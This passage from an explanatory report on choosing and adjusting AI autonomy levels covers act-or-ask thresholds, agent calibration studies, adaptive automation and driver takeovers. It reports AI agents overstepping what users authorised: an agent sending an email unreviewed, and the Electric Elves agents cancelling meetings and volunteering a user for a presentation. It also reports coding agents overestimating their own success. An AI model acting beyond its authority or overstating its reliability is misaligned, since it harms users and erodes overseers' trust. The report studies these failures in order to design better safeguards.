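The email stood out because the agent sent it without showing it to the student first. Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction delegation regret, meaning dissatisfaction that the agent did more than the user would have authorised, even though it did the task competently. They argue that high stakes alone did not cause this reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment would be worse than sending a clumsy email, yet students were content to let the agent check the assignment. In that task, the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before doing anything, whereas the email went to another person and nobody could take it back.

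The two tasks differed in several ways, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show whether students were reacting to the irreversibility, the outside recipient or the social awkwardness. The students also thought the agent did the email task less well than the others, which could explain some of the lost trust. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation, but they had been asked for the most confusing or risky part of the task. The ratings in the second row are better evidence, because students answered the same question about every task and the ratings rose sharply for only one.

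It is debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. This is reasonable, since the student had approved sending the email before there was any text to judge. A mail assistant that treats "reply to this customer" as permission to send may therefore follow its instructions and still upset its owner.

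Eight students were also surprised to find that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. The file did no harm, and they might have been content if the agent had mentioned it. Asking before every such action would bring back the endless prompts.

None of the students ruled out using the agent again, and they rated their agreement that they would use it with the right safeguards at 4.45 out of 5 on average. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. Their regret led them to want narrower limits, which for sending email may be good judgement rather than disuse. They had used the agent for only one session of about 45 minutes, with a test email account, so the study can't show what people do after a month of such surprises.

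### From mismatch to lasting disuse

A complete case would show that a poor level of autonomy frustrates people, that the frustration makes them stop using the system, and that they stay away from it even though it would have helped them. None of these studies follows the same people through all three stages.

There is fairly good evidence that a mismatch frustrates people, but it is mostly short-term. The students disliked an unreviewed email, and in the smart-home experiment, conflicts lowered people's acceptance of the system. In both cases, people gave ratings after a brief trial and had no reason to make a lasting decision.

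The evidence that frustration leads people to stop comes largely from what they say afterwards. Someone who has given up on a pump will probably mention its most annoying feature, whether or not that was why they stopped. Many people with the same complaints carry on. In Perth, 12 families said they disliked the frequent exits, but only five of the 38 who replied had stopped using automatic mode. Nefs also cites a preliminary study in which standard questionnaires about diabetes distress and fear of low glucose did not predict who would be using the algorithm a year later. She suspects that the questionnaires miss the frustrations that technology causes. Such feelings may also matter less than practical obstacles, such as a sensor that keeps failing. Records of early use may be a better warning sign, and she suggests watching how often people leave automatic mode in the first one to three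 months.

How long disuse lasts is also uncertain. In the year-long study by Lal and colleagues, the share who had stopped changed little after six months, so there was no general return. But people may come back to a better version. In the 780G trial with 1.3 exits a week, participants spent 95% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 33% for those who had previously used the 670G. They had volunteered to try a new pump, so they were probably more willing to return than people who had stopped using the old one.

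## Choosing a level for each function

Medtronic's later insulin pump did more by itself than the older one but also gave users more control over its glucose target. A designer can combine changes like these only by choosing a level for each function separately. Parasuraman and colleagues, who divided work into four stages, also give a procedure for choosing the levels:

1. List the functions, splitting each task into its stages.
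2. Propose a level for each function.
3. Check what each proposal would do to the person's workload, situation awareness, reliance on the system and skills.
4. Check how reliable the system is at each function and what a wrong action would cost.
5. Revise the levels, then repeat the checks for any function that has changed.

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" treats the effects on the person as the primary criterion, and reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions or actions as secondary ones. The order matters because a function that the system gets right 99% of the time can look ready for full autonomy when no one has considered who will handle the other 1%, and whether that person will still know how.

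For complaints, the owner first proposes that the mail assistant read each one, look up earlier letters, choose a remedy and send the reply. At step 3 the owner realises that they would no longer notice three customers reporting the same broken part. They would also be badly placed to take over a dispute, since recovery seems to suffer most when automation goes beyond analysis and helps to choose the action. So the owner keeps the choice of remedy. At step 4, a trial shows that one summary in 50 leaves out an important letter, which nobody can spot by reading the summary. In the revised design, the assistant lists the letters it used, the owner chooses the remedy, and the assistant drafts the reply. When the owner repeats step 3, they realise that they could still miss the broken part because they now read summaries. Reading one complaint in ten in full would be a quick way to reduce that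 risk.

The FAA's design standard has a stricter version of step 3. Designers may automate a function only if doing so improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance. This rule makes more sense for functions that a person may have to take back than for something like a newsletter filter. Taken literally, it would rule out the filter, which reduces its owner's involvement in sorting newsletters.

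There is some evidence that a single level of autonomy can suit one part of an operation and harm another. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, scored agents' autonomy task by task in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. Companies near the start of the chain did better with more autonomy, while those closer to the customer did worse. This result comes from one simulated game, so designers can't use it to decide which functions to automate elsewhere.

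### Horvitz's two thresholds

Step 4 requires some way to weigh reliability against the consequences of errors. Horvitz described one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which he developed for LookOut, a mail assistant built as a Microsoft research project. LookOut examined each message a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

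Horvitz gives each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The values below are invented to show the method.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut does nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The expected value of each option is the average of the values of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing is worth 0.65, asking 0.85 and acting 0.60, so LookOut should ask. The best option changes where the expected values of two options are equal. With these outcome values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 86%, and act if it is above 86%.

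The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window bothers users more when they are concentrating on other work. If this lowers the value of an unwanted window from 0.2 to 0, LookOut should act only when the probability that the user wants the window is above 89%. Users could enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz also recommends that a system do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and let the user choose. Designers often overlook this option when they debate whether a system should act or ask.

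### A rule for acting or asking

Costs in minutes are easier to estimate than values between 0 and 1. The same reasoning then needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the system is right.
- C is the cost of a wrong action.
- a is the cost of asking.
- d is the share of errors that the person catches when asked.

If the system acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each error costs C. If it asks, the person always pays a and still suffers the errors they fail to catch. Assuming that a caught error costs nothing more:

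cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

cost of asking = a + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × C

Subtracting the shared part leaves (1 − p) × d × C, the harm that asking would prevent. Acting is cheaper when this is less than a, which means:

p > 1 − a/(dC)

Horvitz has no separate term for d. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the version in which the person catches every error (d = 1). They prove that this version gives the only threshold that minimizes loss, provided the system estimates its own accuracy correctly.

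The table applies the rule to the mail assistant. The costs are illustrative, with half a minute for each question.

| Type of error | Cost of the error | Share the owner catches | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, such as a wrong price sent to a customer | 60 minutes | All | 99.2% |
| Irreversible | 60 minutes | Half | 98.3% |
| Reversible, such as a misfiled message | 2 minutes | All | 75% |
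| Reversible | 2 minutes | Half | 50% |

An assistant that is right 98% of the time should therefore file messages without asking but ask before it sends a price. The thresholds, 75% and 99.2%, differ only because a wrong price does more harm than a misfiled message. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for AI agents and criticises hand-tuned confidence thresholds because they don't carry over between domains or cost structures.

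When the owner catches only half the errors, the table's threshold for sending a price falls from 99.2% to 98.3% because asking prevents fewer errors, not because sending prices has become safer. At that catch rate, if the assistant is right about letters 90% of the time, acting loses 6 minutes per letter on average, and asking loses 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3.5 minutes. An owner who can write the letter in three minutes should do so, but the formula can't yield that level because it compares only acting and asking.

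The assumption that a caught error takes no further time is also doubtful. If correcting one takes a minute, asking saves only C minus one minute. The threshold hardly changes for the 60-minute error but falls from 75% to 50% for the 2-minute error.

### How many errors do people catch?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both a and d in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private.

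With an ordinary approval prompt, people took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the bad requests, so d was 0.45. Another group saw the original restriction, the file's history and a sentence about the combined effect. They took 33 seconds and approved 24%, so d was about 0.76.

With these figures, the rule gives almost the same threshold for a 60-minute error under both designs, 99.0% for the ordinary prompt and 98.8% for the fuller one. But the threshold doesn't measure how much harm remains. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, asking loses an average of about 3.6 minutes per action with the ordinary prompt and 2.0 with the fuller one, so the extra 17 seconds of reading are well worth it.

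People also refused more good requests with the fuller design, 14% compared with 8%. In this example, each wrongly refused request would have to waste about half an hour to cancel the benefit. Hossain and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising that information was uncertain. People who saw the same facts as a log in time order approved 32.5% of the bad requests.

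These values of d are probably too high for everyday use, because people have good reason to stay alert when half the requests they see are bad. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes people supervising agents that operate a computer. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at a third. Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or checked only when something seemed unlikely. These counts don't give d directly, since they omit the errors people caught, but they show that people don't catch every error.

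Asking more often can also lower d. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handle files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The formula treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for how an unnecessary question makes people less attentive to the next one.

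This is a reason to save questions for the actions where they prevent the most harm. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of those in Anthropic's usage data. If that share held for the mail assistant, asking before every irreversible action would add about one question per 125 actions, few enough that owners could probably read each one properly.

### How well does the system know its own accuracy?

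The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, but agents have tended to overestimate it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
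| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the success rates are out of date, but the gap between estimated and actual success shows how badly the rule can fail. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 77% would pass the 75% threshold for a reversible error. If it actually succeeds 22% of the time, acting loses an average of 0.78 × 2 = 1.56 minutes, about three times as long as asking takes.

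Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount. A simple statistical correction brought that model's estimates closer to the true rates but couldn't help it tell good work from bad. Given one success and one failure, the ordinary reviewers gave the success the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When estimates are this uninformative, a designer should ignore them and use the measured success rate for the whole function.

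Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to train that confidence against the eventual outcome of the agent's tasks. In a simulated environment, calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual success) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such estimates may therefore be more useful for choosing the level of autonomy for a type of task than for deciding about a single action.

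Once a system has an estimate, it also has to apply the right threshold for acting on it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, together with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. They estimated the accuracy at which each model was as likely to act as to pass the decision to a person. This threshold ranged from 53% to over 100%, and neither model size nor type predicted it. A threshold above 100% means the model would usually pass the decision on even if the prediction rule were always right.

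They also told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, the same ratio as for the misfiled message, which makes 75% the correct threshold. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the ratio alone made little difference, but with more reasoning the share rose from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision left out of the training. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, it made one up, and its share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Getting a reliable p is therefore much harder than the arithmetic, which is easy to teach or to put in ordinary software outside the model.

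### Costs that the formula leaves out

A rare disaster can account for most of C even if no one has recorded one yet. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong replies each waste 2 minutes, and the other leads to a lawsuit that takes 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of full-time work. The average error then wastes about 102 minutes, and the threshold should be 99.5%. But an assistant that answers 100 messages a day and gets 1% wrong would cause such a lawsuit only about once in three years. An owner who estimated C from the first few months would put it at 2 minutes and set the threshold at 75%.

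If a single loss would close the business, even a correct average can be misleading, because later savings can't make up for that loss. The owner should set a maximum level of autonomy for such actions, however high p is.

Skill loss is another harm that builds up over many decisions. Each reply the assistant sends by itself saves the owner a little time, so under the rule it is justified. But after a year the owner may write worse letters and catch fewer bad drafts, which lowers d. As Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, the owner could keep doing some of the work by hand for practice, even where the formula favours automation.

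Counting only the owner's minutes also leaves out the harm to other people. A wrong delivery date may require a 2-minute apology from the owner and keep the customer waiting at home for an hour. The threshold is 75% if only the owner's time is counted, but rises to 99.2% when the customer's hour is added. Whoever sets the level should include that hour, because the customer has no say in the decision.

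### Long tasks and shared attention

The rule covers one decision, but many agents make many decisions in a row. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 30 steps right, and its errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only about 74% of the time. An early mistake can also spoil every later step that depends on it.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach to such tasks. Its model places checks to minimise the total expected time people spend confirming the work, finding and correcting any error, and redoing later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut the time to finish by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This comparison supports checking partway through, but it doesn't show that the model's spacing beats a simpler rule such as checking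 every five steps.

An agent that lacks a fact can also look for it before asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses how long it should keep looking. In one example, the answer has a 60% chance of being in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The chance that the next search will succeed falls from 30% at the start to 21% after one failure and 8% after three. The agent should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, and after three failures if it is as bad as eight periods.

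Their analysis also shows that a question's priority depends on which other questions are waiting, so a designer can't fix it in advance when several agents share one person. For example, a manager might have two agents with questions, one about an urgent purchase whose details are probably in the records and one about a less urgent purchase whose details probably aren't. The manager should answer the urgent question first. But if a third agent then needs something only the manager knows, the manager should start with the less urgent of the original two questions. The agent on the urgent purchase will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which frees the manager to help the third agent.

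### How many failures before calling an expert?

An agent can decide when to ask for help without estimating p by counting its failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. An attempt at part of a task counted as a failure if it took too many steps. The agent tried to correct itself after each failure, and called a human expert once consecutive failures exceeded a set limit.

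In an ablation study, the researchers varied the limit to measure its effect. On the simpler task, making a wooden sword, the agent succeeded every time with limits up to five. On the more complex task, making a stone pickaxe, success fell sharply once the limit exceeded three. On that task, raising the limit from one to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Most of the saving therefore came before success began to fall, and the researchers used a limit of three in their other experiments.

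With higher limits, the time to finish the complex task also became much less predictable, because the agent sometimes succeeded by luck and sometimes repeated the same failure for a long time. The expert's time levelled off at about 50 to 60 seconds. If a general-purpose model lacks the information that mining stone requires a pickaxe, more attempts may never supply it.

The way the agent asked for help also affected the results. In the main experiment, ten experienced players each helped with 15 tasks. On the hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time without help. When the expert received only the agent's activity log, the agent succeeded 68% of the time and the expert spent 310 seconds per task. When a language model questioned the expert and turned the answers into a plan, success rose to 82% and the expert spent 79 seconds. Better questions can therefore reduce a and improve the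 result, so it is worth asking sooner.

The limit of three failures comes from two tasks in one game and shouldn't be copied elsewhere. Conditions there were also favourable, because the agent could tell when an attempt had timed out and could usually try again with little loss. A mail assistant that sends a wrong price can't tell that it has failed, and after three failures three customers have the wrong price. It could reasonably use a failure limit when searching for a missing order number, but it should ask about the price before sending the first letter.

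## Changing the level during use

The levels in the previous section stay fixed until somebody edits the settings. But the owner of the mail assistant has quiet mornings and frantic afternoons, and a level that suits one may not suit the other. Some systems therefore change level during use. Their designers have to decide who or what makes the change, and how to time it so that the person is ready.

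### Who makes the change

In an adaptive system, the machine changes the level in response to a trigger. The trigger may be an event, such as 50 messages piling up in the inbox, the person's performance, or an estimate of their workload based on heart rate or on how well they keep up with a second task. The person doesn't have to switch levels themselves, but they have to notice each change and work out which jobs are now theirs. An adaptive system fails when the person misses a change or when the system misreads the trigger, for example because the person left the 50 messages unanswered on purpose.

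*Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design* (Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann, 2024) defines an adaptable system as one in which the person decides when and how much to delegate. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes rescue drones that work partly this way. A drone may have permission to track a possible victim as soon as its vision software is confident enough, or it may have to wait for a person to confirm the sighting. A commander can withdraw the permission in weather the software wasn't trained for. The drawback is that someone has to notice that the level no longer fits and then change it. People are most likely to forget to do this when they are overloaded, which is also when they most need the help.

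Under mixed-initiative control, either the person or the system can change the level of autonomy, so the system can help someone who is too busy to ask. But the person has to keep track of the system's changes and reverse the wrong ones. Mixed-initiative control fails when the two keep undoing each other's changes, as the rescue robot and its operators did.

### Experiments on adaptive and adaptable control

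Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied how much a machine did while it was on separately from how much of the time it was on. People ran a simulated control task while also doing a monitoring task. They alternated between manual control and low, intermediate or high automation, with the automation on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time.

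Situation awareness and performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. Performance was best with low automation. Awareness was higher at intermediate levels, but performance was no better and workload no lower. Perceived workload and performance on the monitoring task depended mostly on the share of automated time, and monitoring improved as that share rose. The two effects did not simply add together, since low automation did not do best at the longest share of automated time. A designer therefore can't choose the best level and the best schedule separately and expect the best combination.

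The experimenters set the schedule in advance, so the study shows the effects of part-time automation but not who should switch it on. Parasuraman (2009) reports a test of machine switching in which people supervised several uncrewed vehicles and the software began helping when a person's accuracy at detecting changes fell below a threshold. Both this adaptive help and constant help raised accuracy and situation awareness and lowered workload compared with manual control. Adaptive help raised accuracy and lowered workload more than constant help did.

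*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combines 35 studies and estimates that adaptive automation lowers workload by about half a standard deviation, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.75. This is weak support for letting the machine change the level, because the paper also counts systems in which the user changes it as adaptive, combines comparisons against manual control with comparisons against fixed automation, and does not identify the 35 studies. It also says that Kaber and Endsley found better performance at intermediate levels, when they found it at low levels.

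Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under stress managed the system more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the level themselves. When the machine changed the level in response to poor performance, they sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. This is understandable, since help that arrives after a mistake can feel like a reprimand. Johnson found that changes triggered by performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, while those triggered by the person's state had the largest.

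*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) cites a review by Calhoun that found about ten times as many publications on adaptive systems as on adaptable ones. It also reports an experiment in which 27 people assembled gearboxes with a robot. The robot either adjusted its speed to how close the person was, let the person set the speed with buttons, or kept one speed. People worked fastest with the adaptive robot and reported being more absorbed in the work. With the buttons, they felt more autonomous but found the task more demanding. The researchers do not conclude which approach is better, and the sample was too small to settle the question. The robot also changed only its speed, while the division of work stayed the same, so the experiment provides little evidence about handing over a whole job.

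These results suggest letting the person set the level of autonomy when there is time to think, and letting the machine offer or provide help when there isn't. They don't support using the same arrangement for every system.

### Lower workload but a harder return

The usual objection to adaptive systems is that frequent changes reduce situation awareness. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) provides some evidence for this. Eight people directed simulated aircraft while watching a gauge. The software treated poor performance on the gauge as a sign of overload and switched on an aid for the air traffic task. It switched the aid off when they did well again. Depending on the trial, the aid gathered information, analysed it, recommended decisions or took over aircraft close to the airports.

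The experimenters froze the display three times per trial and asked participants about the aircraft that mattered most. Participants understood the situation slightly better in manual periods than in automated ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .062). Once the aid was off, they landed more aircraft if it had gathered or analysed information than if it had recommended decisions or taken over aircraft. Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had relied on recommendations needed time to go back to spotting conflicts themselves.

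The awareness results are weaker than they look, because the analysis appears to treat 240 rounds of questions (8 people × 5 versions × 2 trials × 3 freezes) as separate observations, although they came from only eight people. Perry and colleagues also did not vary how often the level changed, so they did not test the objection directly. Their results support the narrower claim that returning to manual control can have a drawback, which people would face more often if the level changed frequently.

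That claim is compatible with lower workload, because a workload rating covers a whole session and the harm from a switch occurs in the minutes after it. An adaptive mail assistant could make its owner's day easier on average and still cause a bad reply each time it hands back a half-finished dispute. It would do less harm if it switched rarely and varied how much it looks up and summarises before varying how much it decides.

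### The office agents that cancelled meetings

Electric Elves was a team of software agents that helped a research group at the University of Southern California from 2000. Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong and how the problems were fixed.

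The first Fridays learned from their users' choices when to act and when to ask. If a Friday had learned to ask, it waited for an answer indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. Once the system ran around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too broadly from its training examples.
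- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time limit had expired.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single transfer of control was too rigid. Waiting for the person could hold up everyone else, and taking control back after a fixed time forced the agent to make decisions it was bad at. They replaced the single transfer with a planned sequence of steps. The agent, Friday, might ask its user, postpone the meeting if no answer came, keep waiting, and decide only at the end. Postponing annoys people, but it leaves more time for a better decision.

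### One sequence in numbers

Suppose a meeting with four other people starts at three o'clock, and at five to three Friday doesn't know whether its user is coming. Scerri and colleagues put the average reply time at five minutes for a user at a workstation and an hour for one with a handheld device. The other figures in this example are invented. Friday guesses wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong guess wastes a combined 60 minutes of people's time, so deciding without the user wastes 18 minutes on average. The user always answers correctly. The nuisance of postponing the meeting by 15 minutes counts as 5 wasted minutes.

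If a reply is equally likely at every moment, the chance that none has come after t minutes is e^(−t/m), where m is the average reply time. For a user at a workstation, that is 37% after five minutes and 2% after 20. The plan that includes a postponement therefore costs:

0.37 × 5 + 0.02 × 18 = about 2.2 minutes

The table gives the average cost of each plan in minutes of people's time.

| Plan | User at a workstation | User away with a handheld |
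|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 18 | 18 |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 7.4 | 221 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, decide after 20 | 2.2 | 17.5 |

The right-hand column helps explain the cancelled meetings. Users who are away fail to answer within five minutes 92% of the time, so a rule that appears to consult them nearly always leaves the decision to the agent. Postponing doesn't help much, because most of them still haven't answered after 20 minutes.

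The researchers' own model has a similar pattern, but postponing helps less. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, and adding a postponement raised this to 42.05. With the user away from the department, a postponement lowered the score from 31.4 to 28.0. Waiting indefinitely scored far below zero in both cases.

Asking earlier can be better than either option. If Friday asked the absent user at two o'clock, the chance of no reply by three would be 37%, and the loss would fall to 6.6 minutes. But the earlier answer may be less accurate, because people can better judge whether they will be on time when the meeting is close.

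Under the model, the agent should take control back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the value of the person's better judgement. With four people in the room and a user at a workstation, waiting longer loses an average of 4 × 5 = 20 minutes, more than the 18 minutes that a correct answer saves, so Friday should decide at three o'clock. With three people, the loss is 15 minutes, so Friday should wait. It should then wait forever, because the formula assumes that a user who has been silent for an hour is still likely to reply in the next five minutes. In practice, a long silence suggests that the user has left, so the estimated reply time should rise as the silence continues.

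### How the repaired system performed

Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a method for choosing successive actions when their results are uncertain, to find the best sequence for each situation. The process covered 2,800 situations for each meeting, which differed in details such as the user's location and the time left. A large penalty for wrong cancellations made Friday ask before cancelling. Friday could postpone a meeting at most three times, and it usually chose one long postponement over several short ones. Users could also add firm rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime.

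Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements without being told to. After the change, the agents never repeated any of the four mistakes. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. But some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

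The trial had no comparison group and its users included the developers, so it can't show how well the method would work elsewhere. The contrast with the earlier version in the same office is still strong evidence against a fixed time limit. The act-or-ask rule has the same weakness as a fixed time limit if it treats the downside of asking as constant, because that downside depends on how soon the person answers.

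Planning is not always worth the effort. Friday also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, where costs and reply patterns changed little from week to week. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner for this job with three lines of code, which in tests on past auctions closed the bidding at about the same time as the planner.

### Warnings, thresholds and safe states

Friday could gain time by moving a meeting. A car approaching roadworks can gain some by slowing down, but it still has to warn the driver early enough for them to understand the situation and take the wheel. A system needs to give less notice when it takes over from a person. It can relieve someone who is overloaded at once, as long as it clearly tells them what it has taken over.

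An adaptive system also needs protection against flicker, which is rapid switching back and forth around a threshold. Suppose software rates an operator's workload from 0 to 100, and an aid is on above 60 and off below it. Readings of 58, 62, 59, 61, 57 and 63 would change the level five times. If the aid comes on only above 70 and goes off only below 50, the same readings would not change it. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. However, an operator whose workload stays at 68 gets no help, so the gap should be only a little wider than the ordinary noise in the readings.

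If the readings swing widely, say from 45 to 75 and back, two thresholds don't prevent flicker, but a minimum time between switches does, as long as it gives the person enough time to get back into the task. The rescue robot waited only a couple of seconds, which was too short. The minimum should apply only to the software's routine switches, because a person who wants control back, or a system facing an emergency, shouldn't have to wait for a timer.

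The system also needs a safe state for when it asks someone to take over and nobody does. Many drones fly home or land when the battery runs low. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case from discussions with the US Navy in which flying home would be wrong. If a drone that can float has found someone in the water and no other rescuer is near, it should stay, land on the water when its battery runs out and serve as a beacon. A person can still order it home.

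The safe state depends on what the system is doing when it can no longer continue. Stopping is reasonable for a car on a hard shoulder but dangerous in the fast lane. Returning control to the person doesn't work if they are asleep, as the forced exits from automatic mode in insulin pumps showed. The choice is easier for a mail assistant, which can hold its drafts and tell customers when to expect a reply.

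### How long drivers need

In conditionally automated driving, one step above partial automation, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car asks. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies of how long this takes. Drivers took over faster on average when the situation was urgent, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

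The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning to give drivers. The same meta-analysis found that the average and the spread of takeover times rise together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also produce more very slow takeovers. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang point out that individuals can take much longer than the averages in the analysis, and that collisions come from these outliers.

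In an invented example, takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow drivers. With a 7-second warning, about 2% of drivers take over too late. If watching a film doubles both the average and the spread, about 29% are too late, even though the average driver still has a second to spare. A 14-second warning would bring this back to 2%, but at 100 kilometres an hour, the car would have to detect the problem nearly 400 metres ahead.

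A designer cannot measure takeover times once and set the warning to match. Liang (2025) notes that in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers given more time generally took longer and took over better. A fast takeover may therefore mean only that the driver had to act quickly. Martens and Zhang add that their analysis measured how long takeovers took, not how well drivers performed them, and a driver who takes the wheel within two seconds may still steer into the next lane.

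*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang's review of 100 articles, describes a trade-off in which too short a warning harms safety and comfort and too long a warning makes drivers less alert. Liang's later thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), proposes predicting how long a driver will need and adjusting the warning to suit. An adaptive warning can fail as other adaptive systems do. If the car doesn't detect that the driver has picked up a phone, it will give them too little time to take over. A cautious design would use the prediction only to lengthen a standard warning.

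### How much practice people need

Drivers in the meta-analysis also took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore underestimate how long a car owner would need if they only had to take over twice a year.

In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) measured how practice affected operators of a simulated rescue robot. Ten people could switch between driving by joystick and letting the robot navigate. For another ten, the software could also switch between the two. Everyone trained for 20 to 25 minutes and had to complete an obstacle course within a time limit and without a collision. They then drove the same route through a maze five times, with interruptions from sensor noise and a second task.

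| | Operator switches | Operator and software switch |
|---|---|---|
| First run (seconds) | 290.8 | 291.5 |
| Fifth run (seconds) | 280.1 | 281.6 |
| Expert (seconds) | 273 | 272 |

Both groups improved significantly, but after about an hour and a quarter they had closed only 50% to 60% of the gap between them and the expert, an experimenter who knew the robot well. Their performance had not levelled off, so 25 minutes of training was too little to reach a steady standard, and the study did not establish how much would be enough. Some of the improvement may have come from learning the route, which would not help in an unfamiliar building.

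The two arrangements performed about equally well. Chiou and colleagues now attribute part of the advantage of software switching in their earlier maze experiment to practice. They still expect software switching to help when an operator is overwhelmed or the radio link fails, conditions that this experiment did not include.

The expert drove by hand more than the trained operators did, letting the robot navigate about 60% of the time, compared with their 77% to 79% on the fifth run. There was only one expert, so this may be a personal habit. But it suggests that skilled operators don't simply learn to delegate more, and that training should include deciding when to take control back.

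Chiou and colleagues advise training operators step by step on the controls and the robot's abilities, and where possible tracking their performance until it stops improving. This is practical for a rescue team, but most drivers and owners of mail assistants get no such training. Designers of those systems should therefore assume that each handover may be the person's first in months.

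## Stopping, limiting and undoing what a system does

Users of many AI agents can only let them continue or switch them off. The level of autonomy may then be wrong because the suitable level, somewhere in between, isn't available. A driver who takes over from an automated car has finer control, since they can steer or brake gently.

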